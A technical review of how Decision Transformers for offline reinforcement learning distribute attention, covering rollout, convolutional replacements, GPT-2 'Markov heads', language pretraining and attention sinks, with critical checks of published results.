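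In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary Decision Transformer on the Hopper medium dataset with a context of 20 timesteps. The first layer's attention map, which covers all 59 tokens, is striped. The weights extend across the whole window but dip regularly in the returns-to-go columns.

Returns can easily produce such dips because the 20 return tokens in a Hopper window are nearly identical and tend to get similar scores. If each return scored 1 lower than the other tokens, the returns' total share of attention would fall from 34% to 16%. The head would still get the same information from 20 tokens, so the model may still use the return despite the dips, although *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* argues that returns get too little attention.

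The dips could also have been there before training. For this dataset, Kim and colleagues doubled the model's width to 256, which doubles the typical spread of the initial scores to about 0.1. Initialisation alone could then make the return columns 10% or even 20% darker than their neighbours. They don't report the depth of the dips or show a map from an untrained model, so training probably caused the dips, but this has not been established.

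### Differences between layers

The Hopper map covers only the first of three layers. *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares attention maps from successive layers on Walker2d. In the standard model, tokens of the same type receive similar weights across the whole context, and the layers look alike. The pattern therefore repeats from one timestep to the next, with almost no dependence on time or content.

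The paper's explanation also starts from shared embeddings, which give tokens of the same type similar scores. Training could separate these tokens, but the paper argues that predicting only the next action does too little to make the model learn the distinction. The paper's modified model is therefore trained to predict the next state and return as well. Another version adds a token for the "action region", a coarse description of the action that divides each of its dimensions into three ranges. This version has four tokens per timestep, so its attention pattern repeats every four tokens.

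Attention in both modified models is more selective, and different blocks focus on different tokens. The later blocks attend more to action tokens than to returns or states. In the version with action regions, they split their attention between the regions and the actions. The paper links the focus on actions to what Janner and colleagues saw in the Trajectory Transformer.

A late layer that prefers action tokens may be retrieving a summary of the timestep rather than the action itself. The action is the last token of its timestep, so its position may have gathered information from the return and state before it. The modified models also have to predict the next return, and the action token is the last position before that return appears in the input. Training therefore encourages the model to store both a summary of the timestep and a forecast of what follows at that position.

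Past actions do not always help an ordinary Decision Transformer. Its normalised score on Hopper's medium-replay data rose from 82.2 to 85.6 when Kim and colleagues removed the action tokens from its input.

The modified models score higher on average across nine locomotion datasets, with 78.4 for the model with extra predictions and 80.8 for the version with action regions, compared with 74.7 for the standard model. However, the gain varies widely within Walker2d, the task that the maps come from. The version with action regions gains 20 points on medium-replay data and less than half a point on medium-expert, and the paper does not identify which dataset it used for the maps. The extra training targets may also have caused both the higher scores and the selective attention, in which case the attention would not explain the scores.

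Both modified models have four layers with four heads each, and both performed worse with only one head per layer. Having several heads therefore helps, but attention maps for each block do not show what each head attends to. If a near-uniform map is an average over heads, some of those heads could still be selective.

### Several heads, the same states

Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, looked at individual heads in a larger model with eight layers of eight heads. The tasks come from ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom, in which the agent has a first-person view. In Deadly Corridor, the agent must reach the end of a corridor lined with enemies, and in My Way Home, it must find a green vest in a maze of rooms.

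The agent can press several buttons at once, and the model uses one token for each component of the action. Deadly Corridor has four components, for turning, walking, sidestepping and attacking, so a timestep takes six tokens. My Way Home has two, so a timestep takes four tokens.

The most prominent columns in these maps belong to particular moments and do not recur at every timestep. In Deadly Corridor, several heads attend strongly to the states at step 5 (when an enemy comes into view), step 21 (when the agent fires) and step 25 (just after the attack). Two heads connect the state at step 21 with the attack components of the actions at steps 31 and 32, shortly before the agent fires again. In the expansion, this kind of attention would come from the part of $c_j$ that is specific to one state, not the part that all states share.

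My Way Home produced similar maps. In layer 2, several heads focus on a few states, and one head's focus appears to move from step 3 to step 21 to step 41 as the agent approaches the goal. Most of the other heads in that layer focus on states slightly before or after these. Moodley and colleagues conclude that the heads are partly redundant. If so, disabling one of them might change the agent's behaviour very little, even if its map makes it look important.

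Some heads in layer 6 attend to action tokens instead. While the agent turns a corner, later steps attend to a set of earlier turning actions. This is hard to interpret because each action token in this model also contains the embedding of the image the agent saw at that step, so a head that attends to the "turn left" token also receives the view of the corner.

The maps come from one evaluation run per task, and Moodley and colleagues selected examples from the 64 heads. They identified the key states by looking at what was happening at the steps with high attention. In a corridor full of enemies, many steps would look significant in hindsight. A stronger test would be to mark the important events in many runs before looking at the attention maps, then compare how much attention those events and other steps receive.

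The model also works without position vectors. Removing them raised the average reward in Deadly Corridor from 14.9 to 16.2 but lowered it in My Way Home from 0.96 to 0.86. Moodley and colleagues suggest that the many similar views along the corridor are easier to recognise when the same image doesn't come with a different timestep vector each time.

The evidence for differences between layers and heads rests on a small number of maps.

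| Study | Task | Tokens per timestep | Layers × heads | Maps shown | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janner and colleagues | Hopper | 15, or 16 with return-to-go | 4 × 4 | one head in layer 1, one in layer 3 | not stated |
| Kim and colleagues | Hopper | 3 | 3 × 1 | layer 1 | not stated |
| *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* | Walker2d | 3, or 4 with action regions | 4 × 4 in the modified models | by block | not stated |
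| Moodley and colleagues | ViZDoom | 6 or 4 | 8 × 8 | selected heads | one per task |

Wang and colleagues give more detail about their Hopper and HalfCheetah maps, which average attention over the first 1,000 steps of running the model, the length of one full episode. None of these samples is large enough to show how much a head's pattern varies between episodes or between training runs.

### Tracing attention back to the input

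Attention maps from later layers, such as the later blocks in Walker2d and layer 6 in ViZDoom, are harder to interpret than first-layer maps because each position's vector already mixes information from other tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout averages each layer's attention map $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual stream, and multiplies the results from the last layer to the first:

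$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Each entry of the matrix product sums the weights of all paths between an input token and a final position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. When a layer has several heads, Abnar and Zuidema average the heads' attention maps before multiplying across layers.

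Suppose that in layer 1 of a two-layer model, the previous action's position puts 60% of its attention on the state before it and 40% on itself, while the current state's position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the current state's position puts 80% of its attention on the previous action's position and 20% on itself. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix. After layer 1, the action's position therefore consists of 70% action and 30% previous state. In layer 2, the current state's position takes 40% from the action's position and 60% from its own. Combining the layers assigns 28% to the previous action, 12% to the previous state and 60% to the current state, whereas the raw layer 2 map gives the action 80%.

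Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a language task where the important words are known. A model with six layers of eight heads read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, measured how much the prediction changed, and correlated these changes with the attention weights.

| Average correlation with the effect of removing a word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
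|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Raw attention was informative in the first layer and almost useless in the middle of the network. Rollout improved with depth, but at its best it only matched raw attention in the first layer. Rollout's advantage over raw attention was also much smaller in a pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. In that model, the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.13 for rollout in the last layer and 0.09 for raw attention.

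These tests used models without a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that with a mask, rollout will favour early tokens, and they recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a causal model that takes images and text as input. It found large artefacts at the last two image positions and suggests the mask may have caused them. On a question-answering benchmark, rollout located the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention inside the model and measures the effect on the output.

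The fixed average with the identity matrix, which gave poor estimates for the untrained locomotion model, also assigns a weight of $(1/2)^L$ to the path that stays in the residual stream in every layer, whatever the model has learned. That weight is 12.5% for three layers and 0.4% for eight. The adaptive mixture in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* avoids this problem by estimating the proportions for each layer.

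Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that rollout also leaves out the value matrices, the normalisation and the feed-forward networks. They applied it to transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other measurements. The rows of the rollout matrix grew more alike with depth, so every position appeared to draw on the inputs in nearly the same proportions. Multiplying attention maps can produce this similarity by itself, so the researchers do not treat it as evidence of learning. They compared trained models with randomly initialised ones and found that the two groups gave more weight to different inputs. A rollout map of a Decision Transformer would need the same comparison before anyone could attribute its stripes to training.

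## Attention to the most recent tokens

In a task with the Markov property, the latest return and state contain everything an optimal decision needs, so attention to the latest tokens should be enough. Kim and colleagues make the same argument from Markov chain theory, but in the Hopper model they trained from scratch, the striped first-layer attention map extends over all 20 timesteps in the window. They concluded that attention suits this kind of data poorly and replaced it with simpler operations that cover only nearby tokens. The resulting model scored much higher on Hopper.

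Attention maps from other models trained from scratch do not all agree with this one. In *Long-Short Decision Transformer*, Wang, Karanasou and colleagues (2025) found dispersed first-layer attention on AntMaze and HalfCheetah, using a single sequence from each. But the ordinary Decision Transformer that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same Hopper dataset that Kim and colleagues used came to focus on recent positions late in training.

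### Learning the attention map directly

Kim and colleagues removed the query and key matrices and replaced the computed attention map with a table of trainable numbers, one for each pair of positions. They trained this table together with the value matrix, and it stays the same for every window. On Hopper's medium data, its large entries formed a narrow band along the diagonal, so each position drew only on the few tokens just before it. The model also scored far better than the Decision Transformer. Kim and colleagues infer that the spread-out map is an artefact of computing weights from queries and keys.

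The experiment shows that a good Hopper policy can work without distant tokens. It is weaker evidence about the original model, because the table differs from attention. The table has 1,770 entries per layer, compared with 131,072 in the query and key matrices at width 256, and the table's entries stay the same whatever the tokens contain. Kim and colleagues also do not mention applying a softmax to the entries, and without one a row need not sum to 1.

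The table also represents distance directly, since one of its entries always connects the latest state to the token three places earlier. The locomotion Decision Transformer has to learn that connection from timestep vectors that count from the start of the episode, so it must learn to match step 400 with 399 and step 401 with 400, for example. A narrow band is therefore easy for the table to learn and hard for an attention head, whether or not the band is useful. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses a similar table in a goal-reaching policy to impose an order on the tokens.

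Shortening the context is a more direct way to stop a Decision Transformer from attending to old tokens. Kim and colleagues tried this and averaged the scores over the medium and medium-replay datasets.

| Context length | 20 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 77.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Walker2d | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 39.8 | 39.3 | 39.4 |

Shortening the window lowered the model's score slightly on two tasks and barely changed it on the third, which suggests that attention to distant tokens was not holding the model back. On HalfCheetah, Kim and colleagues also removed the attention module, and the model still averaged 39.5.

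### Convolution and pooling in place of attention

Kim and colleagues' final model, Decision ConvFormer, replaces attention with convolution, a weighted sum over a fixed number of neighbouring tokens. *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* had prepared the ground for this change. That 2021 paper argued that the success of transformers in vision comes from their overall structure, and showed that even plain averaging of neighbouring tokens could take the place of attention. In Decision ConvFormer, the output at position $p$ for entry $q$ of the token's vector is

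$$C_{p,q} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} w^{\text{type}(p)}_{q,l}\, X_{p-l,\,q}$$

where $X$ holds the normalised token vectors and $L$, the filter length, is normally 6. Return, state and action positions each have their own set of weights, and training fixes these weights for all inputs. The change cuts the parameters that mix tokens from about 198,000 to 8,000 in the standard locomotion model.

On Hopper's medium data, the convolution model scored 92.5 and the Decision Transformer 68.4. Much of that gap depends on model width. At width 128 the scores were 69.7 and 63.1, and doubling the width added 23 points for the convolution model and 5 for the Decision Transformer. Kim and colleagues tried six requested returns for each model and reported the best result. Across nine locomotion datasets the gap was smaller, with the convolution model averaging 82.2 and the Decision Transformer 76.4. When Zhao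 and colleagues later ran the convolution model themselves, it scored 79.7 on Hopper's medium data.

A filter of length 6 covers about two timesteps, but each of the model's three layers extends its reach by five tokens. The output at the latest state position can therefore depend on 16 tokens, back to the state five timesteps earlier. Kim and colleagues varied the filter and context lengths on Hopper's medium data, so reach can be compared with performance.

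| Operation | Context length | Tokens within reach of the latest state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 20 | 59 | 68.4 |
| Convolution, $L = 3$ | 8 | 7 | 83.5 |
| Convolution, $L = 3$ | 20 | 7 | 90.1 |
| Convolution, $L = 6$ | 8 | 16 | 92.5 |
| Convolution, $L = 6$ | 20 | 16 | 94.2 |
| Convolution, $L = 30$ | 20 | 59 | 93.5 |

Fixed weights and fewer parameters explain convolution's advantage better than the exclusion of old tokens does. In the last row, filters of length 30 let the model reach all 59 tokens, as attention can, and it still scores 25 points more than attention does. The two rows with $L = 3$ differ by 6.6 points, although the model can use the same seven tokens in both. The longer window must help in some other way, perhaps because each training update then covers more timesteps.

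Convolution also did well outside locomotion, averaging 86.2 on eight Atari games with a context of 8 timesteps, compared with 62.2 for a Decision Transformer with a context of 30 or 50. A hybrid that kept attention in the last layer and used the longer contexts reached 94.7. Local mixing thus accounts for most of the improvement, but attention seems to help when rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. Kim and colleagues warn that the pure convolution model may not suit tasks with hidden information or long-range reasoning.

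The Long-Short Decision Transformer splits each token's vector into two parts, sending one through attention and the other through a convolution whose weights depend on the current token. On Hopper's medium data it scored 87.2, less than the 92.6 that Wang, Karanasou and colleagues list for Decision ConvFormer. They also varied how much of the vector went to each branch. On Hopper's medium and medium-replay data, convolution alone worked best, and they describe the patterns from the attention branch as harmful there. On medium-expert data, convolution alone did worse than the mixture.

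*Less Is More* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) went further and removed learned mixing across time. Its model, Decision HiFormer, merges the return, state and action of each timestep into one token, then averages across timesteps with no trainable weights. It scored 9.3% higher than the Decision Transformer on D4RL and ran 73.6% faster. *Unified token representations for sequential decision models* (2025) also merges the three tokens, in transformer and convolutional versions.

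Huang and colleagues present dispersed attention as a weakness of the Decision Transformer. They found that the entropy of its attention tended to peak at low points in reward. Their attention maps also show most of the weight on states and little on returns or actions. After merging, entropy was lower and rewards were higher.

The entropy is lower partly because merging leaves fewer tokens. It reduces a window of 59 tokens to about 20, which lowers the entropy of perfectly uniform attention from 4.08 to 3.00. The link between entropy and reward may also have another cause, since a robot that is about to fall may produce both unusual attention and low reward. The success of pooling is further evidence against dispersal as the main problem. An average weights every token in its range equally, which is the most dispersed attention possible over that range, yet the model with pooling outperforms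 the Decision Transformer.

### When the past helps to predict recorded actions

The Markov property does not cover the choices of the recorded policies, so history can still help to identify which of several policies is acting. Suppose that each policy $\pi_k$ chooses its action from the current state alone. Leaving returns aside, the best prediction is then

$$p(a_t \mid \text{history}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{history})\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

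and the evidence for policy $k$ adds up over the episode:

$$\ln p(k \mid \text{history}) = \text{constant} + \ln p(k) + \sum_{t' < t} \ln \pi_k(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})$$

For example, suppose one policy turns left 80% of the time, another turns left 20% of the time, and both are equally common in the data. Given only the current state, the chance of a left turn is 50%. If four of the last five actions were left turns, the odds are 64 to 1 that they came from the first policy, and the chance of another left turn rises to 79%.

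Each past step contributes one term to the sum, no matter how long ago it happened, so a head that gathers this evidence should spread its attention over the whole window. When the data come from several policies, diffuse attention may be optimal for the training objective.

This argument does not explain Kim and colleagues' Hopper map. A single, partly trained policy produced the medium dataset. If that policy acts on the current state, older tokens add no information about the next action beyond what the current state and return-to-go provide. Attending to them is then useless in principle, although it may do no harm. The medium-replay data contains many successive versions of a policy, which could be why the averages in Kim and colleagues' context test fell when the window became shorter.

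Wang, Karanasou and colleagues also point out that data from several policies need not be Markovian. Yet they classify all the locomotion datasets as Markovian and the maze datasets as non-Markovian, even though medium-replay and medium-expert both mix policies. Their Hopper results only partly support the argument. Attention helped on medium-expert data, which comes from two very different policies, but not on medium-replay data, which comes from many. They suggest that the model may simply do better on higher-quality data.

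In the mazes, the controller's current waypoint is hidden, but its recent path helps to reveal it. Wang, Karanasou and colleagues tested this setting on Maze2d with the goal's position added to the state. In the large maze, Decision ConvFormer's hybrid version scored 57.7, and running its convolution filters and attention side by side raised the score to 98.3. Attending to a longer history therefore appears to help, although the arrangement of the layers also changed. A longer filter did not help in a related test on a medium AntMaze dataset, where going from 6 to 12 tokens lowered the score from 69.5 to 52.3.

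Better prediction of recorded actions can also lead to worse control. At test time, the history contains the model's own actions. If they resemble those of a mediocre policy, the model may continue to predict that policy's actions, although a high requested return works against this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Feature Fusion* warns of this overreliance on suboptimal past experience and has the model learn how to combine features of the whole sequence with features of the current step. *Decision Mixer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same trade-off by selecting tokens according to the task.

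### Markov heads in GPT-2

Convolution builds a preference for recent tokens into the model. The Markov heads that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-2 already have such a preference from training on text. Their definition uses the matrix that determines a head's scores, $P = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. A head is a Markov head if

1. every entry on the diagonal of $P$ is positive, and
2. the average size of the diagonal entries is more than $r$ times the average size of the others, with $r = 8$.

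If $P$ were exactly a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the score between two tokens would be proportional to the dot product of their vectors. Each token would then attend to itself and to tokens that resemble it. The latest state token would attend to itself and perhaps to other recent states, since a robot's state changes little from one step to the next.

A Decision Transformer that starts from GPT-2 still needs new embeddings for returns, states and actions, so Zhao and colleagues asked whether the preference survives random inputs. Their theorem takes token vectors $x_i$ with independent, normally distributed entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The average scores are then

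$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_i^{\top} P\, x_i\right] = \sum_k P_{kk}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[x_i^{\top} P\, x_j\right] = 0 \quad (i \neq j)$$

The off-diagonal entries average to 0 because they come from products of independent entries with mean 0. On average, therefore, a token's score with itself is positive and its score with any other token is zero.

The proof uses only the positive diagonal, not the ratio in the second condition. The result for averages therefore also applies to heads 3 and 4 (counting from 0) in GPT-2's first layer, which satisfy the first condition before fine-tuning but fail the second. The off-diagonal entries matter because they make individual scores vary around the average. Zhao and colleagues address this variation with a second result, which bounds the probability that a random set of tokens breaks the pattern. The bound contains unspecified constants, so it can't be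 calculated for a particular head.

#### Where the threshold comes from

To choose $r$, Zhao and colleagues required that a token give itself at least half of its attention. They treated the average diagonal entry $m$ and the average off-diagonal entry $n$ as attention scores, and applied a softmax over $d = 64$ dimensions:

$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + (d-1)e^n} \geq \frac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m - n \geq \ln(d-1)$$

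Substituting $m = rn$ gives $r \geq 1 + \ln(d-1)/n$. Their published formula, $r > \ln(d-1) + 1$, follows only if $n = 1$. It gives a minimum ratio of about 5.1, and they chose 8. But they report that the off-diagonal entries, $n$, average about 0.01, which would require a ratio of about 415. At a ratio of 8, a token would place 1.7% of its attention on itself, barely more than the 1.6% it would under uniform attention.

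The calculation also applies the softmax to the wrong things. Attention divides weight among tokens, not embedding dimensions, and the entries of $P$ become scores only after multiplication by two token vectors. The theorem points to a better estimate. The smallest GPT-2 has vectors of width 768, and 64 is the length of each head's queries. If the diagonal entries average 0.08 and the token vectors have entries of typical size 1, a token's average score with itself is

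$$\frac{768 \times 0.08}{\sqrt{64}} \approx 7.7$$

while its scores with other tokens vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.2. In a window of 59 tokens, the last token would then put about 95% of its attention on itself. A threshold of 8 is therefore reasonable for these numbers, although the published derivation does not justify it. The ratio cannot identify such heads in general. Halving every entry of $P$ leaves the ratio unchanged but reduces the token's weight on itself to about 40%.

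#### Whether fine-tuning can remove them

A second theorem concerns fine-tuning. Suppose that the ratio starts at least $\rho$ above the threshold, that no gradient exceeds $B$ and that the learning rate never exceeds $\eta_0$. Each entry of $P$ can then move by at most $\eta_0 B$ per step, and the head remains a Markov head for any number of steps $N$ that satisfies

$$N < \min\left\{ \frac{\rho}{r+1} \cdot \frac{\overline{|P_{ij}|}}{\eta_0 B},\; \frac{P_{ii}}{\eta_0 B} \right\}$$

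where $\overline{|P_{ij}|}$ is the average size of the off-diagonal entries and the second term must hold for every diagonal entry. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Markov heads can never turn into other heads during fine-tuning. The theorem guarantees less than that, because it covers only a limited number of steps.

That number depends on the optimiser. With a learning rate of 0.0001, gradients of about 0.000001 and off-diagonal entries of about 0.01, the first term gives 11 million steps for each unit of $\rho$, far more than the 100,000 steps of training. However, the proof refers to Adam, which rescales gradients so that each weight typically moves by about the learning rate at each step. If the entries of $P$ moved that much, the guarantee would shrink to about 11 steps for each unit of $\rho$.

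The measurements are more convincing than the theorem. In GPT-2's first layer, heads 1, 5 and 10 met both conditions before and after fine-tuning. Heads 3 and 4 lost their positive diagonals during fine-tuning, which changed their classification.

### What Markov heads do for control

To measure a head's importance, Zhao and colleagues replaced its output with zeros and recorded how far the predicted action moved:

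$$\text{importance of head } i = \lVert \tilde a - \tilde a_{-i} \rVert_2$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the normal prediction and $\tilde a_{-i}$ is the prediction without head $i$. On Hopper's medium data, the Markov heads had the highest scores in the first layer.

A head that attends to one token may also score high because its output is large. A diffuse head averages many value vectors, which partly cancel. The average of 59 independent vectors of equal size is about 13% as long as one of them, so zeroing a diffuse head removes much less than zeroing a head that attends to one token. The importance score also doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found that Markov heads were important in PointMaze too, where starting from GPT-2 made performance worse.

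The table compares their average results over three training runs. Results for Hopper and HalfCheetah are normalised scores, where higher is better. Results for PointMaze are the number of steps to the goal, where lower is better.

| Task | Decision Transformer | GPT-2 start | GPT-2 start with gating | Decision ConvFormer | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.4 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 57.7 |
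| Hopper, medium-replay | 74.1 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.8 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| PointMaze, medium | 158.7 | 188.0 | 146.3 | 236.3 | 134.0 |
| PointMaze, large | 195.3 | 257.3 | 203.0 | 288.0 | 162.0 |

Using GPT-2's weights added about 10 points on Hopper's medium data but lengthened the average path through the large maze from 195 steps to 257. Decision ConvFormer, whose design similarly favors nearby tokens, also did well on Hopper and poorly in the larger mazes. Zhao and colleagues attribute the maze results to the need for memory, because the agent observes its own position and the goal but not the walls.

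The last column complicates that explanation. Conservative Q-learning found the shortest paths in both mazes, although it normally chooses actions from the current state alone. The walls do not move between episodes, so a network can learn their layout during training without remembering the current path. History probably matters more for imitating the controllers that generated the data, so it would help a Decision Transformer even if an agent can solve the maze without it.

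#### Changing the weight of the heads

Zhao and colleagues' remedy for the mazes leaves the Markov heads intact but lets the model turn them down. A small gating network computes a weight $G_i(x)$ for each head from the input vector $x$, and these weights sum to 1:

$$y(x) = \sum_i G_i(x)\, \text{Head}_i(x), \qquad G(x) = \text{softmax}(W_G\, x)$$

Gating shortened the average path in the large maze from 257 steps to 203, close to the ordinary Decision Transformer's 195, but had almost no effect on Hopper's medium data. A randomly initialised model performed about as well on locomotion with the same gates as without them.

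With 12 heads, equal gates would give the three Markov heads a combined weight of 0.25. On Hopper's medium data with a context of 20, the learned weight was 0.488, almost twice as much. In the large maze, the weight fell from 0.397 with a context of 10 timesteps to 0.167 with 50, while the average path shortened from 236 steps to 203. On Hopper, the same increase in context reduced the weight only from 0.505 to 0.440 and slightly lowered the score. The model thus relied less on Markov heads where a longer history was useful.

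Zhao and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty on the Markov heads, adding 0.1 times their combined gate weight to the training loss. On Hopper's medium data, this lowered the combined weight from 0.488 to 0.184, and the score fell from 77.4 to 70.8, not far above the ordinary Decision Transformer's 67.4. On Walker2d's medium data, the score fell from 79.9 to 73.3. This is better evidence than the zeroing test because the model could adapt to the change during training, and the test measured the score rather than only a change in action. Zhao and colleagues do not report a matching penalty on three other heads, which would show whether the drop is specific to Markov heads.

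It is less clear why these heads help. A head that attends only to its own token brings in no information from other positions, and the latest state token already contains the state. The head applies another learned transformation to its own token, much as a feed-forward layer does. It may help on Hopper because it leaves out older tokens, or because GPT-2's value and output matrices provide a useful transformation.

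Zhao and colleagues also initialized Decision Transformers from the text part of CLIP, which was trained to match captions with images, and from GPT-J, which was trained to predict the next word, as GPT-2 was. Neither model has Markov heads. On Hopper's medium data, the CLIP version scored 66.9 and the GPT-J version 71.6, compared with 77.9 for the GPT-2 version. This fits the view that Markov heads cause the gain, but the models also differ in training data and, in CLIP's case, in objective. Zhao and colleagues were surprised that GPT-J lacks Markov heads, because it means that training a model to predict the next word does not reliably produce them.

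### What pretraining on language transfers

The idea of starting from a language model goes back to Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They reported a score of 79.1 on Hopper's medium data with GPT-2's weights, compared with 67.6 for the original Decision Transformer. A much smaller model pretrained on Wikipedia articles, with three layers of one head each, scored 82.1. A GPT model pretrained on the pixels of images scored only 5.7. Starting from language weights also made training three to six times faster.

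In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) examined what these models had carried over from text. Fine-tuning changed GPT-2's weights only slightly, which fits the survival of heads 1, 5 and 10. Takagi then reduced the context to a single timestep, so the model received only the current return and state before choosing an action.

| Medium dataset, one timestep of context | GPT-2 start | Random start |
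|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.7 | −0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| Walker2d | 69.0 | 69.1 |

With GPT-2's weights, the model did as well on Hopper with the shorter window as it had with 20 timesteps. Takagi suggests that pretraining on language gives the model something equivalent to context. Markov heads would explain this result more simply, since a model that attends mostly to the current token loses little without the others.

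A preference for recent tokens does not explain why the randomly initialised model failed, because it can make little difference when the context is one timestep and there are no older tokens to attend to. The model also had enough information, since the GPT-2 version scored 83.7 with the same input. Training more likely caused the failure, as GPT-2's weights seem to give a large network a better starting point. Takagi used only one random seed, so an unlucky run is also possible.

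Another of Takagi's experiments suggests that the benefit extends beyond a few heads in the first layer. Takagi replaced one of the 12 blocks in a random model with the corresponding block from GPT-2, then trained the model on Hopper with one timestep of context. Replacing any block except the second sped up learning. Early in fine-tuning, the average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to stayed almost constant in most of GPT-2's blocks but changed considerably in the random model. However, that distance can't exceed two tokens when the input is a single timestep.

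*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) questioned whether language matters by comparing pre-training on Wikipedia with pre-training on sequences from a random Markov chain, in which each of 100 symbols depends only on the one before. It used 20 random seeds and averaged the scores from the last part of training, whereas Reid and colleagues had reported the best score reached at any point.

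| Final normalised score | No pretraining | Wikipedia | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 58.2 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 46.7 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 81.0 | 94.0 | 99.6 |
| Average over 12 datasets | 67.7 | 69.9 | 73.6 |

Pretraining on Wikipedia made almost no difference on Hopper's medium data, where Reid and colleagues had found a large gain. Pretraining on data from the Markov chain did better than Wikipedia on average, with a quarter as many steps. Chains in which each symbol depended on the previous two or five gave no further improvement.

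Pretraining on a one-step chain should encourage a model to attend to the current token, which contains all the useful information about the next one, and this would fit an explanation based on Markov heads. But the same paper also reports results for models pretrained on symbols drawn independently at random, where no token helps to predict the next and so training doesn't reward attention to recent ones. Those models still outperformed both the models without pretraining and those pretrained on Wikipedia. Synthetic pretraining also improved conservative Q-learning, whose networks have no attention. At least part of the benefit of pretraining must therefore come from something other than attention to recent tokens.

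## Attention to the start of the context and to distant events

In large language models, the first token in the context often receives more attention than all the others together. In a Decision Transformer this token is a return-to-go, so a bright first column in an attention map can look like attention to the requested return even when it has another cause. The causal mask can brighten that column, and so can an attention sink, a token that receives much attention although its content matters little.

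### Telling the mask, a sink and real use apart

If attention is uniform, the mask alone raises the first token's column average to 7.9% in a 59-token map, but it doesn't give that token more weight than the others within a single row. A weight far above the uniform 1.7% in the row that produces the action must therefore come from training. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) avoids most of the inflation by averaging over only the second half of the rows, which lowers the uniform baseline for 59 tokens from 7.9% to 2.3%.

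The mask's bias towards early tokens grows with depth, and Chowdhury calls this the true origin of attention sinks. But the derivation assumes uniform attention weights, so it cannot explain why a trained head gives one token more than half its attention.

The table lists observations that would separate the three explanations in a Decision Transformer.

| Observation | Causal mask | Attention sink | Real use |
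|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token in a late row | close to uniform | far above uniform | above uniform when the information is needed |
| Untrained copy of the model | same pattern | no concentration | no concentration |
| Window starts one timestep later | pattern stays at the start | usually moves to the new first token | stays with the original return or event while it is visible |
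| First token's content replaced with another episode's | attention barely changes | attention and action barely change | action changes |

The replacement test needs a control because the action may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Neighbouring returns-to-go differ by the reward between them, so changing one return implies a reward that never occurred. Making the same replacement at another old return token would show how large this effect is.

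Chowdhury compared trained and untrained models in this way, using a Qwen2 language model and 200 sequences made of 300-token excerpts from different documents. In the trained model, influence on the last position rose sharply where one excerpt ended and the next began. The untrained model's curve was smooth, so training must have produced these peaks.

### Why a head may need a sink

An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token holds useful information. If the head spreads them evenly, it adds an average of all the value vectors to the residual stream. It can add almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a very small value vector. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply.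 Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens the text, whose value vector is the smallest in the sequence.

This requires large differences in score. For one of 59 tokens to receive 95% of the weight, its score must exceed the others' by

$$\ln\frac{0.95 \times 58}{0.05} \approx 7.0$$

if the others' scores are equal. Scores in the untrained locomotion model typically vary by only 0.05.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks cannot be solved without a sink. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero at every other position. If a one-layer model puts noticeable weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, its value matrix must shrink those tokens almost to nothing. Their content is then missing when the model has to average them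 at the trigger. The model can therefore solve the task only by putting nearly all its attention weight on the opening marker at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer.

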